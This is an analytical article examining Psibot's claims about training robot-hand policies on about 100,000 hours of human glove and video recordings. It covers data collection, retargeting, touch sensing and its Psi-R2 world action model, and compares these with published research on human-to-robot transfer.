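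The claim of sub-millimetre accuracy may refer to a stationary hand, or to recordings after software has corrected them. *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery* supports the second reading, as it describes corrections before and after recording. But it gives no measurements that confirm such accuracy during normal work. Psibot's own robotic hand is not that precise, since its manual allows for up to 5mm of play at the fingertips. An error of a few millimetres probably matters little for picking up a bag, but a lot for fitting a part into a phone.

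The figures for bare-hand video also conflict. Psibot puts the typical error in millimetres, whereas Machine Heart's *How 100,000 Hours of Human Data Propelled Psi‑R2 to Lead MolmoSpaces* describes many first-person recordings as accurate only to centimetres. Psibot's figure may be for video it has already processed.

### What the dataset contains

Psibot trained the two models it released in April on 95,472 hours of human recordings and 5,417 hours of robot recordings. The company counts 294 scenes, 4,821 tasks and 1,382 types of object in the human recordings, which average about 20 hours per task, though some tasks probably have far more than others.

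The 95,472 hours of human data include both glove and bare-hand recordings, and Psibot doesn't give the split. The split matters because the company treats the two differently. It considers precise glove recordings, made under controlled conditions, a possible replacement for robot data in the last stage of training, and uses less precise recordings only for broad pre-training. If most of the hours are bare-hand video, the dataset is less unusual than you would expect from the use of gloves.

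The manual also claims that Psibot's first dataset, Psi-SynNet-v0, was already on the same scale as the data for large language models. Gasgoo puts the dataset at tens of thousands of hours. The manual's claim is hard to reconcile with Yao's estimate, or with Psibot's own complaint that robotics lacks data.

Psibot has released 1,000 hours openly, about 1% of the total. Machine Heart found a Psibot dataset called SynData on Hugging Face, with about 1,460 downloads by 13 May. This is almost certainly the same release. Other researchers can inspect this sample, but Psibot chose it, so it may be better than the rest.

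### Why record people who are already working

Wang puts the full cost of collecting data with gloves at about a tenth of the cost of teleoperation. The figure is plausible, because a glove replaces an expensive robot and a worker can wear it during an ordinary shift. But Psibot has not published the calculation, and an hour of human data may be less useful than an hour of robot data. If training needed ten hours of glove recordings to match one hour of teleoperation, there would be no saving. Deng and Zhou's result is mildly encouraging, since 1,000 hours of ordinary video did better than 100 hours of robot data, and glove recordings contain more information than video.

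Psibot's other argument concerns takt time, the time a production line allows for one step. A factory can't avoid this limit by choosing an easier task or a slower method, as a laboratory can. In Psibot's illustration, a robot arm can move at up to 1,200 units of speed. A person controlling it remotely reaches 800 at most, while a worker using their own hands can record at the full 1,200. A step that takes the worker 10 seconds would then take the teleoperator at least 15, and a policy that copied the teleoperator would be too slow for a line that allowed 12. Workers have also spent years refining their routines, so the recordings contain efficient methods as well as quick movements.

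The numbers are only an illustration, but Generalist agrees that teleoperation is slow, blaming delays, poor visibility and the lack of force feedback. It also reports that GEN-1 can assemble a box in 12.1 seconds, against about 34 for earlier models. But Generalist attributes part of this gain to learning from experience, and says the model can work faster than its demonstrations. Slow demonstrations therefore don't permanently limit a robot's speed, which weakens Psibot's argument.

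Recording people doesn't guarantee a natural pace either. 环球时报, a Chinese newspaper, reported that dozens of data collectors from the online retailer JD.com deliberately slowed every movement to get clean footage as they tidied the shelves of a closed supermarket. The speed advantage depends on recording people who have a real job to finish.

### A million hours in a year

Psibot wants to reach one million hours in 2026, which means adding roughly 900,000 to its spring total. Suppose it had 150 working days, with each person producing six usable hours a day:

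900,000 ÷ (150 × 6) = 1,000 people recording at once

Finding the workplaces, supplying the equipment and processing the recordings would be harder than paying the wages. At an assumed 30 yuan an hour, wages would come to 27m yuan, or about $4m.

Six usable hours a day is also optimistic. Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua University researcher who founded the AI company Shengshu, told 环球时报 that a team of several hundred employees had collected a little over 10,000 hours in more than 100 homes. The project took about half a year, including one or two months to train the model. If 200 people had recorded for 80 days, each would have produced less than 40 minutes a day. Zhu's team also designed its own equipment, so the daily figure was probably higher once recording began. But even at two hours a day, Psibot would need 3,000 people.

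AIgazine put Generalist's collection at 270,000 hours in November 2025, growing by 10,000 hours a week, which fits the half a million hours Generalist announced in April. Psibot would have to add 30,000 hours a week for 30 weeks, three times Generalist's rate.

The company may not plan to record everything itself. Gasgoo reports that Psibot intends to launch a portable version for crowdsourcing, and the Chinese text of *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery* ends by inviting companies that are expanding their own data collection to work with Psibot. Wang repeated the one-million-hour target to The Next Web in July. Psibot does not appear to have published a new total since then, and less than a month of the year remains. It will probably miss the target unless it counts partners' recordings or large amounts of simple video.

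### Who has good data

Wang told The Next Web that even leading Silicon Valley laboratories such as OpenAI and Meta "don't have good data". For Meta, the public evidence partly supports this. Its best-known collection of first-person video, Ego4D, contains 3,670 hours from 931 people, according to Robotics Center's *Ego4D*. That is about a twenty-sixth of Psibot's human data, though Meta may have more that it has not released. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) also note in *EgoDex* that Ego4D lacks built-in hand-pose labels. Their own dataset, made at Apple, has 829 hours.

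OpenAI may not have much robot data, and what it has is not public. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee connecting the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and having it paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was strikingly good. Painting requires little of the grip and force control that Psibot wants to teach, but the experiment suggests that a strong general model may need less specialised data than Wang assumes.

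The claim looks weaker when extended to robotics companies. Generalist has disclosed about five times as much human data as Psibot. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, reports that Generalist's August model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task without further training after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of non-robot movement data and more than 7,200 hours from robots in real homes. In *EgoSuite-Open100K*, Lightwheel AI plans to offer researchers 90,000 hours of head-camera video with 3D hand poses, as part of a larger collection. JD.com wants 10 million hours within two years and may involve up to 600,000 people.

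| Project | Hours | Kind of data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psibot | 95,472 | gloves and bare-hand video | *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery* |
| Generalist | over 500,000 | wearable devices, mainly pincers | Generalist |
| Riemann-1.0 | 232,000 | mostly first-person human video | 一水 |
| Being-H0.7 | 200,000 | first-person human video | 一水 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 100,000 | handheld grippers | Xiaomi |
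| EgoSuite-Open100K | 90,000 planned | head-camera video with hand poses | Lightwheel AI |
| HumanNet | 1 million | internet video | Deng and Zhou |
| JD.com | 10 million planned | first-person video | 环球时报 |

These totals are not directly comparable, because a pincer records how two surfaces close on an object. That suits a gripper but leaves out most of what five fingers do. Psibot may well have one of the largest collections of detailed hand movements. But its claim to have built the first models pre-trained on 100,000 hours of human data can be true only if "human data" excludes recordings of people holding pincers, since Generalist had passed that figure months earlier.

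### The people in the recordings

Psibot saves the most money when production-line workers and cashiers record their normal shifts, because their employer already pays them and nobody has to hire dedicated collectors. Those workers may also be helping to train a machine to do their jobs. Psibot's technical account and manual don't mention consent, extra pay or the treatment of other people who appear on camera. Workers may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, and an employer that owns shares in Psibot has its own interest in the recordings.

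Other collectors disclose more. Lightwheel AI says all its participants gave informed consent to the collection, annotation, controlled release and licensed use of the data. Its software blurs faces, number plates and other identifying details, and people check the results. Reka, an AI company, pays people to film in their own homes and workplaces, but releases the raw videos uncut, with only basic integrity checks. If this description is literally true, the videos still show the faces of any relatives or colleagues who walked past. Humaid's *EgoViz-120* contains 120 hours of people doing their actual jobs, including preparing food and cleaning restrooms.

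A cashier can agree to wear a head camera, but that consent doesn't cover the customers being filmed. JD.com's plans raise the same problem on a larger scale because they include homes and medical settings as well as shops. Psibot's gloves have an advantage because they record finger angles, which don't show anyone's face, but the company still pairs them with video.

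## Turning human motion into robot training

A recording of a worker's hand can't control a robot directly. The robot's fingers differ from the worker's in length, joints, strength and speed, and its hand looks different on camera. Roboticists call these differences the embodiment gap. The first step in bridging it is retargeting, which converts recorded human joint positions into positions for a robot's joints.

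The simplest form of retargeting copies angles, so that when the worker's knuckle bends by 30° the robot's does too. But if the robot's thumb is longer or sits further out, the same angles can leave a gap where the worker's thumb and finger met. A common alternative is to match the fingertips. Software searches for the robot joint angles q, within the limits of each joint, that minimise this sum over all the fingers:

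Σ ‖robot fingertip(q) − human fingertip‖²

The fingertips then end up in nearly the right place, but the fingers are sometimes bent in a way that weakens the grip. Neither method is exact. Psibot's lighter glove has 22 angle sensors, but its robotic hand has only 16 driven joints, so the conversion must combine or discard some measurements.

Retargeting errors come on top of the glove's own measurement errors. Suppose retargeting sets the joint at the base of a 7cm finger wrong by 5°. The fingertip moves by the length of the finger times the angle in radians:

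70mm × (5 × π/180) ≈ 6mm

A small error in the copied positions hardly affects a grip on a cloth bag, but a robot fitting a part into a phone will miss the slot. Even perfectly copied positions can fail, because motors respond and push differently from muscles. Psibot corrects retargeted movements with reinforcement learning inside Psi-W0.

### Raw data in, raw data out

Psibot otherwise does as little conversion as it can. It maps human joints onto the joints of one particular robot and leaves the camera images unaltered, so the model trains on pictures of a human hand but must output movements for a robotic one. *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery* calls this "raw data in, raw data out" and cites the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Psibot doesn't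 aim for a model that works on any robot, which it considers an open research question and less important for commercial use.

The company tried three more elaborate methods and dropped them. The first erased the person's arm from each image and painted in a robot's. The second added an auxiliary keypoint loss, which penalizes the model during training when it misplaces points such as the fingertips. The third used a shared representation, which pushes the model to encode human and robot examples in the same way.

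Psibot objects that most such methods work by blurring the difference between people and robots. This makes picking and placing easier to learn, but people and robots move differently, and in long or precise tasks a model that ignores this makes errors that ruin the job. Psibot adds that its plain approach has little advantage on small datasets and pulls ahead only once there is enough data. The argument is plausible, but the company published no tables or ablation figures, which would compare results with and without each method. It also hasn't disclosed how much data is enough.

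Tests outside Psibot mostly favour image editing. *Masquerade* (2025) removed people from everyday videos, overlaid a rendered robot, and reported that even simple overlays substantially improved what policies learned. In *Bridging the Embodiment Gap* (2026), a policy for a simulated humanoid grasping a drink made smaller prediction errors when it learned from human videos converted into robot videos than when it learned through a method that aligned human and robot data. These experiments were far smaller than Psibot's, so they don't contradict its claim about large datasets. *Cloak* (2026) points out that rendered robots can clash with the background, and that generative editing takes a lot of computing and can invent details. For tens of thousands of hours of video, the computing alone might be a good reason to leave the images unedited.

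The evidence on shared representations is harder to interpret. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) combined 28 hours of cooking videos with robot demonstrations of six tasks. When the demonstrations came from only three settings per task, training on robot data alone gave an average success rate of 12%. Adding the videos raised it to 41.5% with the best design, but only to 16.6% with a method that made human and robot representations more similar.

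That result is weaker support for Psibot than it looks, because the main problem was probably that the method also compresses each image into a single vector. Compression without the alignment gave 14.7%. Separate input and output layers for humans and robots did much better than shared ones, which reached 17.5%. This is clearer evidence, and it suggests Psibot is right that a model should be able to treat human and robot movement differently. But it took the kind of engineering that Psibot regards as a bottleneck. Li and colleagues had to design the model carefully and match the apparent size of objects in the two sets of images.

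Physical Intelligence, the developer of π0.5, more directly tested training on human recordings without image editing or an alignment penalty. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded 14 hours of people doing four jobs and trained π0.5 on the recordings as if the person were another robot. The recordings always included something that the robot data lacked, such as an unfamiliar home or sorting eggs by colour. Adding them raised the success rate for tidying a spice rack from 32% to 71% and for tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. Accuracy at sorting eggs rose from 57% to 78%, while the score for clearing a table rose only from 53% to 63%.

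The researchers then repeated the experiment with versions of the model pre-trained on less varied robot data, or none. The human recordings didn't help when the model had no such pre-training or only a quarter of the usual variety, but did help from three quarters upwards. Psibot describes a similar threshold, but this one concerns the variety of robot data, and Psibot has about 18 times as many hours of human data as robot data.

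Kareer and colleagues also found that the model's representations of human and robot examples moved closer together as transfer improved. This seems to conflict with Psibot's claim that blurring the distinction between them does harm, although overlap that develops during ordinary training may have different effects from overlap forced by a penalty. The robots had two-jaw grippers, and the model learned to open and close them from robot data alone, so the study doesn't test finger control.

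### Whether to mix human and robot data

Psibot pre-trains on human and robot recordings together. Wei, Jing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ψ0* that this is a mistake because one policy has to learn two fundamentally different patterns of movement. Their model, from a laboratory at the University of Southern California, controls a walking humanoid with three-fingered hands.

To train Ψ0, researchers first teach a vision-language model to predict the next position of the wrists and fingertips, mostly from the 829 hours of video that Hoque and colleagues recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset. They then freeze that model and train a separate module to output joint angles, using about 30 hours of humanoid data. Finally, they fine-tune this module on 80 demonstrations of each task. Because the model learns which joint angles to use from the robot data, nobody has to map human finger joints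 onto the robot's.

The researchers tested Ψ0 on eight long household tasks, with ten trials each. Its overall success was over 40% higher than that of baselines trained on more than ten times as much data. This is strong evidence that a small, clean dataset can work better than a large, untidy one, and a reason not to judge Psibot by its hours of data alone.

It's weaker evidence against mixing, because the competing models differed from Ψ0 in design as well as in training data, and Wei and colleagues don't report training Ψ0 itself on everything at once. The first stage also mixes in a little humanoid data (31 hours). On the one task used for detailed ablations, human video raised success from two trials in ten to six, and adding the humanoid data to the same stage raised it to eight. With ten trials per version, the second gain could be luck, but there's no sign that mixing did harm. Ψ0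 also performed poorly when conditions changed, succeeding in two trials out of ten with new backgrounds, two with new positions and four with new objects.

*UniWAM* (2026) could reconcile the two positions. It pre-trained a world action model on between 250 and 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without an equal amount of human data, and tested it in unfamiliar conditions. Adding human data made results worse when the datasets were small, but it began to help at 1,000 hours and helped more as the datasets grew. If this holds generally, Ψ0 has so little robot data that it makes sense to keep human and robot data separate, while Psibot, with 5,417 hours of robot data, has enough to mix them. However, about 95% of Psibot's mixture is human data, a proportion *UniWAM* didn't test.

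Psibot wants to eventually do without robot data. In internal experiments, it replaced the robot data in post-training (the last stage, which prepares a model for particular tasks) with converted human recordings. This worked well for picking and placing objects and for grasping bags, but success stayed relatively low for assembling phones and inserting parts of boxes, as one would expect given the 6mm error.

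Other results also suggest that the need for robot data depends on the task and earlier training. *HumanEgo* (2026) compared ways to split half an hour of recording time between human video and robot data. Training on human video alone gave 95% success, against 65% for robot data alone, and every mixture did worse than human video alone. But *HumanEgo* depends on a representation designed to look the same for humans and robots, a kind of design that Psibot dropped.

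In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that human demonstrations reduced the need for robot data when teaching a robot to fold cloth, but did not remove it. With 100 robot demonstrations, adding 500 human ones brought success to 80% in familiar conditions. With only 20 robot demonstrations, the same human data was not enough. Success returned to 80% when the model first trained on a broad collection of human recordings and about 90 hours of data from robots doing other tasks.

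### How transfer grows with more hours

The best evidence for collecting human data on Psibot's scale comes from NVIDIA. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a VLA on up to 20,854 hours of human video, then fine-tuned it for a robot with 22-joint hands, using 100 robot demonstrations for most tasks. The five tasks all needed precise finger control and included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. Performance improved steadily with more video and showed no sign of levelling off.

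Errors in predicting unseen human movements fell just as regularly. Zheng and colleagues fitted them with a formula in which L is the error and D the number of hours:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

This can't be right as printed, because the error would become negative at about 3,000 hours. D is probably in thousands of hours, which would mean the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. The line would then reach zero at about three million hours, so it has to flatten before that.

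*EgoScale* also supports Psibot's choice of retargeting. Converting human movements into robot joint angles before training worked most consistently. Training on wrist movements alone did badly, and training on fingertip positions gave uneven results because small errors turned into implausible joint angles. The training also carried over to a robot with simpler three-fingered hands, so a company that retargets for one hand may still be able to use the training on another.

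Later studies are less encouraging. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) held the robot data fixed and varied the human data from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. On a real robot's recordings, the error in predicting wrist movement fell by 20% for a VLA and 19% for a world action model, but predictions of finger movement did not improve consistently. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) tested policies in simulation, and *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) tested them on four real tasks.

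| Study | Human data | Measure | Change as hours rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | task completion score, real robot | 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Yuan and colleagues, VLA | about 18 to 1,850 hours | success in simulation | 38.3% to 43.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues, world action model | about 18 to 1,850 hours | success in simulation | 39.6% to 45.4% |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, first configuration | 100 to 10,000 hours | success in simulation, familiar conditions | 71.2% to 80.0% |
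| *Open-HumanWAM*, second configuration | 100 to 50,000 hours | success in simulation, familiar conditions | flat, at 87.4% to 89.0% |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | 0 to 7,831 hours | success on a real robot | rose at every step |

The gains in *EgoStudy* are small enough that chance could explain either one, given 240 trials per model, though it helps that both models improved. The flat row may reflect limited room for improvement, since that configuration was already succeeding nearly nine times in ten. *Open-HumanWAM* reports that extra hours still helped it in unfamiliar conditions. Unfamiliar conditions matter more to a company selling robots to warehouses, where the goods keep changing.

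The disagreement over fingers may also be smaller than it looks. Four of the five dataset sizes *EgoStudy* tested are smaller than the smallest in *EgoScale*. Yuan and colleagues also suspect that errors in hand positions estimated from video hide small finger movements. If they are right, Psibot's gloves address the problem in the recordings people made while wearing them, though the share of such recordings is unknown.

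*EgoStudy* also found that its world action model gained little from additional human data when it used a 5-billion-parameter video generator, Wan2.2, instead of a 14-billion-parameter one. Psibot builds both its models on what appears to be the same Wan2.2 generator. It has about 50 times as much human data as *EgoStudy* used, which may compensate, but the result suggests that a larger generator might help Psibot more than additional recordings would.

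Several groups also found that a small amount of matched data makes the rest more useful. After pre-training, Zheng and colleagues added 50 hours of human data and four hours of robot data, recorded with matching cameras on similar tabletop tasks. The model could then fold a shirt with an average success of 88% after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Versions that lacked either the large human dataset or the matched one failed. In *EgoVerse*, a study across several laboratories, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) found that eight hours of varied human data brought little benefit until they added two hours that matched the robot's tasks and surroundings. Psibot agrees that finding paired human and robot examples is important, but it has not described a matched dataset of this kind.

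### Which recordings are worth having

Psibot ranks variety of tasks first in its training recordings, variety of objects second and variety of scenes a distant third. It reasons that the video generator has already learned what different rooms look like, so a policy built on it can cope with new backgrounds even if the recordings show few of them. Learning new tasks is much harder, and the company found that models handled them better after training on more kinds of task.

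*EgoVerse* reports a conflicting result on scenes. Punamiya and colleagues found that recording the same people in more scenes improved predictions for unseen scenes, and that beyond a moderate amount of data, new scenes helped more than extra recordings in old ones. But the study measured predictions of human movement, not robot performance, and its policy used a small image-recognition network instead of a video generator. Psibot's ranking could therefore be right for its own models but not for others.

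A result from *Ego4WAM* is harder to dismiss because it comes from a world action model. When trained only on robot data, the model put objects in a basket in 60% of trials in familiar surroundings but in none in a new scene. Adding human demonstrations from the new scene raised the success rate there to 20%. The robot had learned from just 300 demonstrations, so a much larger dataset might have helped, but using a video generator doesn't guarantee that a policy will work in a new scene.

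Sun and colleagues also tested the top of the ranking. They started with 1,000 hours covering 500 common tasks. Collecting 4,000 hours of the same tasks raised the model's generalisation score on a robot benchmark from 5.0 to 7.8. Expanding to 6,000 tasks took 12,000 hours but raised the score only to 7.0, and adding rare tasks reduced precision. The researchers fine-tuned each model for the benchmark before testing it, so the results are weaker evidence about entirely new tasks, where Psibot thinks variety matters most. Still, they are a concern for Psibot, which averages about 20 hours per task and wants to assemble phones. It might do better to record its target jobs in depth before adding thousands of others.

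Psibot also ranks kinds of measurement. It puts precise 3D hand positions far above touch, and touch above 2D features (extras such as keypoints and object outlines, not the video itself). To test the value of precision, the company recorded the same task with devices of differing accuracy, converted the recordings into robot movements and used Psi-W0 to generate the results. Psibot's own glove did best, but Psi-W0 was trained partly on recordings from that glove, so the test may favour it.

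An independent study provides better evidence. Li and colleagues labelled the same videos in two ways, once by combining several camera angles and once with HaWoR, the hand-tracking system that Psibot modified by removing a module. Average success was 41.5% with the more accurate multi-camera labels and 24.7% with the HaWoR labels. Results also worsened steadily as the researchers added more artificial noise to the accurate labels. This supports spending money on accurate measurement, though even the HaWoR labels produced better results than using no human data.

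Video can be valuable even when training ignores the hand positions. In *Ego4WAM*, training on 15,000 hours of video without hand labels raised average benchmark success from 3.2% to 9.5%. About 12,000 of those hours had reliable labels, and training on them with the labels, but without the video-only step, reached 6.4%. The two kinds of training used different amounts of data and computing, and the model reduced each human hand to a two-jaw gripper, so precise finger positions were unlikely to help. Still, the result suggests that cheap head-camera video may provide much of the benefit of broad pre-training, so the gloves could be reserved for tasks that need fine finger control.

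### Touch

Psibot's gloves also contain fabric touch sensors. The company argues that contact is what human and robot hands have most in common, because fingers of any shape have to press on an object to lift it. It says collecting touch data from people costs less than a tenth as much as collecting it from robots, whose sensors are often unstable and record in incompatible formats.

Most robots have no touch sensors. To run on them, Psibot's model predicts touch as an output, alongside movement, rather than taking it as an input. For human recordings, the training software compares the predicted touch with the glove's measurements and corrects the model. For robot recordings, it masks the touch channel so that missing or incompatible readings don't affect training. A model that can predict when and where contact will occur has learned something about collisions that video alone may not show.

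The drawback is that the robot anticipates contact without feeling it. If a box is heavier than expected and starts to slip, a model trained this way can react only to data from the cameras and joint sensors. Psibot's own hand has force sensors in its fingertips, but the masking leaves their readings out of training. The company reports that touch data clearly improved its world model and the model's ability to anticipate contact, but gives no figures.

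Other groups also work on touch. *Ego2Real* (2026) trains two-handed robots from human demonstrations that combine first-person video with touch. It cites TouchBridge, an October 2026 method that uses touch to guide the transfer from human to robot hands.

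## Psi-R2, the model that controls the robot

Psi-R2 is the policy that Psibot trains on these recordings. It takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "fold the box". It outputs a short video of what the cameras should record next and the joint movements that should make it happen. The robot carries out the movements. Several research groups have asked this year whether the robot needs the video.

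Psi-R2 is a world action model because it predicts video and actions together. *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery* argues that it is also a vision-language-action model (VLA), since it takes in images and words and outputs actions. Unlike most VLAs, which start from a model trained on text and still images, Psi-R2 starts from a video generator.

### From noise to frames and movements

That generator is Wan2.2, an open model from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, in a version with 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It takes a picture and a sentence and generates a clip that continues from the picture. Psibot writes its name as Wan2.2-IT2V-5B-480P, which is almost certainly the model that EasyWAM (2026), another world action model, lists as Wan2.2-TI2V-5B.

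*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds a policy from the same generator and describes the generator's parts. A text encoder turns the instruction into numbers. A compressor shrinks video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called latents, and can expand the latents back into frames. A large network called a diffusion transformer, or DiT, does the generating.

Generation starts with latents that contain only random noise. The DiT reads them along with the current image and the instruction, and estimates how each number should change to look more like real video. Software moves the numbers a small step in that direction and repeats the process, ten times in Fast-WAM. To turn the generator into a policy, engineers also start the robot's next movements as noise, so that the same procedure produces both video and actions. The target is the distribution

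p(future frames, actions | current image, instruction)

The standard way to train such a model is flow matching. Let y be a recorded example, with the real next frames and the real actions, and let ε be random noise of the same size. The training software picks a number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

y_t = (1 − t) × y + t × ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean recording, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The straight path from the recording to the noise has the direction ε − y. The network f has to predict that direction from the mixture, and training reduces its squared error, averaged over many examples:

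L = ‖f(y_t, t, image, instruction) − (ε − y)‖²

Suppose the correct movement for one joint is 0.4 radians, the noise is 1.0 and t is 0.5. The mixture is 0.7, and the network should predict 0.6, the noise minus the correct movement. At run time, a perfect network would start from 1.0, subtract 0.06 in each of ten steps, and arrive at 0.4. A real network needs several steps because many movements are possible at the start, and its estimate improves as the noise decreases.

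Yuan and colleagues calculate this loss separately for actions and video, then add the results:

L = L(actions) + λ × L(video)

A larger λ makes errors in the video count for more.

Psibot discloses only that it trains Psi-R2 to predict frames and actions jointly. It has not published the loss, the value of λ, the number of frames and actions in each prediction, or the number of denoising steps. Psi-R2 probably uses a loss close to the standard one, as other models built on Wan do. Psibot also hasn't disclosed whether the actions have their own network. Fast-WAM adds one with a billion parameters, while NVIDIA's DreamZero passes video and actions through a single network.

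Psibot says such choices matter less than how a developer manages the data, including the proportions of human and robot recordings and the order in which the model trains on them. But it credits the generator for Psi-R2's ability to cope with unfamiliar scenes. In its experiments, models that started without Wan's trained parameters often failed in new scenes.

### Why predicting video might help

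Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, the paper that introduced DreamZero, split the target into two simpler problems. Leaving out the joint positions, their split is

p(frames, actions | image, instruction) = p(frames | image, instruction) × p(actions | image, frames)

The first factor is video prediction, which the generator has largely learned from web video. The second is inverse dynamics, which means working out which movement leads from one frame to the next. If a box is on the table in one frame and 5cm higher in the next, the hand holding it must have risen by about 5cm. The policy therefore needs robot data mainly to connect visible changes with joint movements.

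A VLA learns p(actions | image, instruction) directly. It usually learns only from errors in its predicted actions, a few dozen numbers at a time. A model that also predicts video learns from errors in the predicted motion of every object in view as well.

DreamZero is built on a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan. Ye and colleagues trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation from 22 environments, then tested it in new places with new objects. On familiar kinds of task it averaged 62.2% progress, a measure that gives credit for partly finished work. The best VLA averaged 27.4%, despite earlier training on thousands of hours of other robot data. On ten tasks absent from DreamZero's training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% and the best VLA 16.3%.

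Most of DreamZero's failures occurred because the video generator predicted the wrong events and the robot carried them out, so a better generator should produce a better policy. A smaller experiment on easy pick-and-place tasks supports this. The 14-billion-parameter version made 50% progress and a 5-billion-parameter version made 21%, because the smaller generator produced faulty video more often. Psi-R2 uses a 5-billion-parameter generator, the size that gained little from extra human data in *EgoStudy*. Psibot most likely chose the smaller generator for speed, and may be giving up a good deal of ability.

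NVIDIA's comparison with VLAs is less reliable than the averages suggest. In the smaller experiment, VLAs of both sizes made 0% progress when trained from the same starting point as DreamZero. VLAs can learn to pick up fruit, so the training data or method probably suited them badly. On a second robot, DreamZero completed 22.5% of its attempts at unfamiliar tasks and two VLAs completed 12.5% and 7.5%, but these are only nine, five and three successes in 40 attempts each. The lead also shrank when Ye and colleagues trained the models further for particular jobs. DreamZero was clearly ahead at packing fruit, and about level at folding shirts and clearing tables. Psibot also trains Psi-R2 for particular jobs, so these last results are closer to how it uses the model.

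Fast-WAM is a cleaner test because Yuan and colleagues removed video prediction from training and kept the network and data the same. Average success fell from 91.8% to 83.8% on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and from 97.6% to 93.5% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks. When a real robot had to fold towels, the version trained without video prediction succeeded only 10% of the time. This is good evidence that learning to predict video improves a policy.

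The best counter-evidence comes from the same towel test, where the most successful and fastest model was π0.5, a VLA that had already trained on a large amount of robot data. Without that earlier training, π0.5 did much worse than the models that had learned from video. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* when they changed the cameras, lighting and object positions in LIBERO. π0.5 succeeded in 84.4% of trials, more than any world action model they tested. One of those models, LingBot-VA, reached only 70.5% despite having trained on video and large amounts of robot data.

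The ranking reverses on RoboTwin, where Fast-WAM scores 91.8% and π0.5 scores 79.8%. Together, these results suggest that video prediction can replace a lot of robot data, which is valuable to a company with far more human recordings than robot ones. They don't show that a world action model beats a VLA when both have plenty of data. Nobody outside Psibot can tell how much of Psi-R2's ability comes from predicting video, because Psibot hasn't published a comparison with a VLA trained on the same 100,000 hours.

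### Whether the robot needs the video while it works

Fast-WAM learns from video prediction in training but skips it at run time. It passes the current image through the generator once and produces actions without generating future frames. It scored 91.8% on RoboTwin, slightly higher than the 90.6% and 91.3% of two versions that did generate future frames. Each prediction took 190 milliseconds, against 810 for the version that generates the video first and then the actions. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be valuable mainly in training.

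Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same generator and Fast-WAM's settings, and found that this conclusion holds only in familiar conditions. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, the version that generated video scored 97.8% and the version that skipped it scored 96.9%. The gap widened when the researchers changed the scene, used fewer demonstrations or withheld whole groups of tasks. They also built a third version, Simple-WAM, which runs the generator once on pure noise and passes its internal results to the action network, without producing a clean frame.

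| LIBERO test | Generates the video | Skips the future | Simple-WAM | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% | 84.4% |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% | 91.5% |
| New tasks | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| New tasks, after training on video of them | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% | – |
| Time per prediction | 287ms | 62ms | 75ms | – |

Pure noise helps because the generator has learned to replace it with a plausible future, so even the first pass produces a rough prediction that the action network can use. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise with zeros, success on new tasks fell from 97.2% to 9.8% in one group of LIBERO tests, probably because the generator had never been given such an input before. Finishing the video can even make the actions worse. If a changed camera angle causes the generator to make an error, the completed frames contain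 that error and the actions follow it.

The row for new tasks after video training is the most relevant to Psibot. Training on video of the withheld tasks, without any record of the robot's movements, raised success from about 6% to 70%, but only in versions that used the predicted future at run time. On a real two-armed robot, the same kind of video raised Simple-WAM's success rate from 2.2% to 87.8% on a new sorting task. Psibot hopes for a similar effect from recordings of people, but its problem is harder because those recordings show human hands, while the LIBERO videos showed the same robot.

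In a small test for DreamZero, Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of human video, again without movement data, and average progress on nine unfamiliar tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the rise, though adding video from another robot produced a similar increase.

Other work this year also looks for a compromise between generating everything and generating nothing. *GlanceWAM* (2026) generates future images only occasionally, in parallel with control, and reports that these images improved results by 7.8% on simulated kitchen tasks. *iWAM* (November 2026) runs the generator once, like Simple-WAM. In training, it first works backwards from a recorded future to the noise that would have produced it, so the action network learns from internal results that match what happened.

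Psibot doesn't say which of these approaches Psi-R2 follows. It describes the model's output as future frames and actions, which suggests that the model generates video at run time. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that Psi-R2 would have lost much of its ability to handle new goods and surroundings if Psibot had dropped that step completely to save time.

### Learning a job from fewer than 100 attempts

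After pre-training, Psibot trains Psi-R2 further on fewer than 100 robot trajectories, each a recording of one attempt at a task. The company reports that this is enough for phone assembly, industrial packaging and paper-box folding. It is probably referring to fewer than 100 trajectories per task, though the wording could also mean fewer than 100 in total. If each attempt takes two minutes, recording 100 would take a little over three hours, which would make it cheap to move a robot to a new job.

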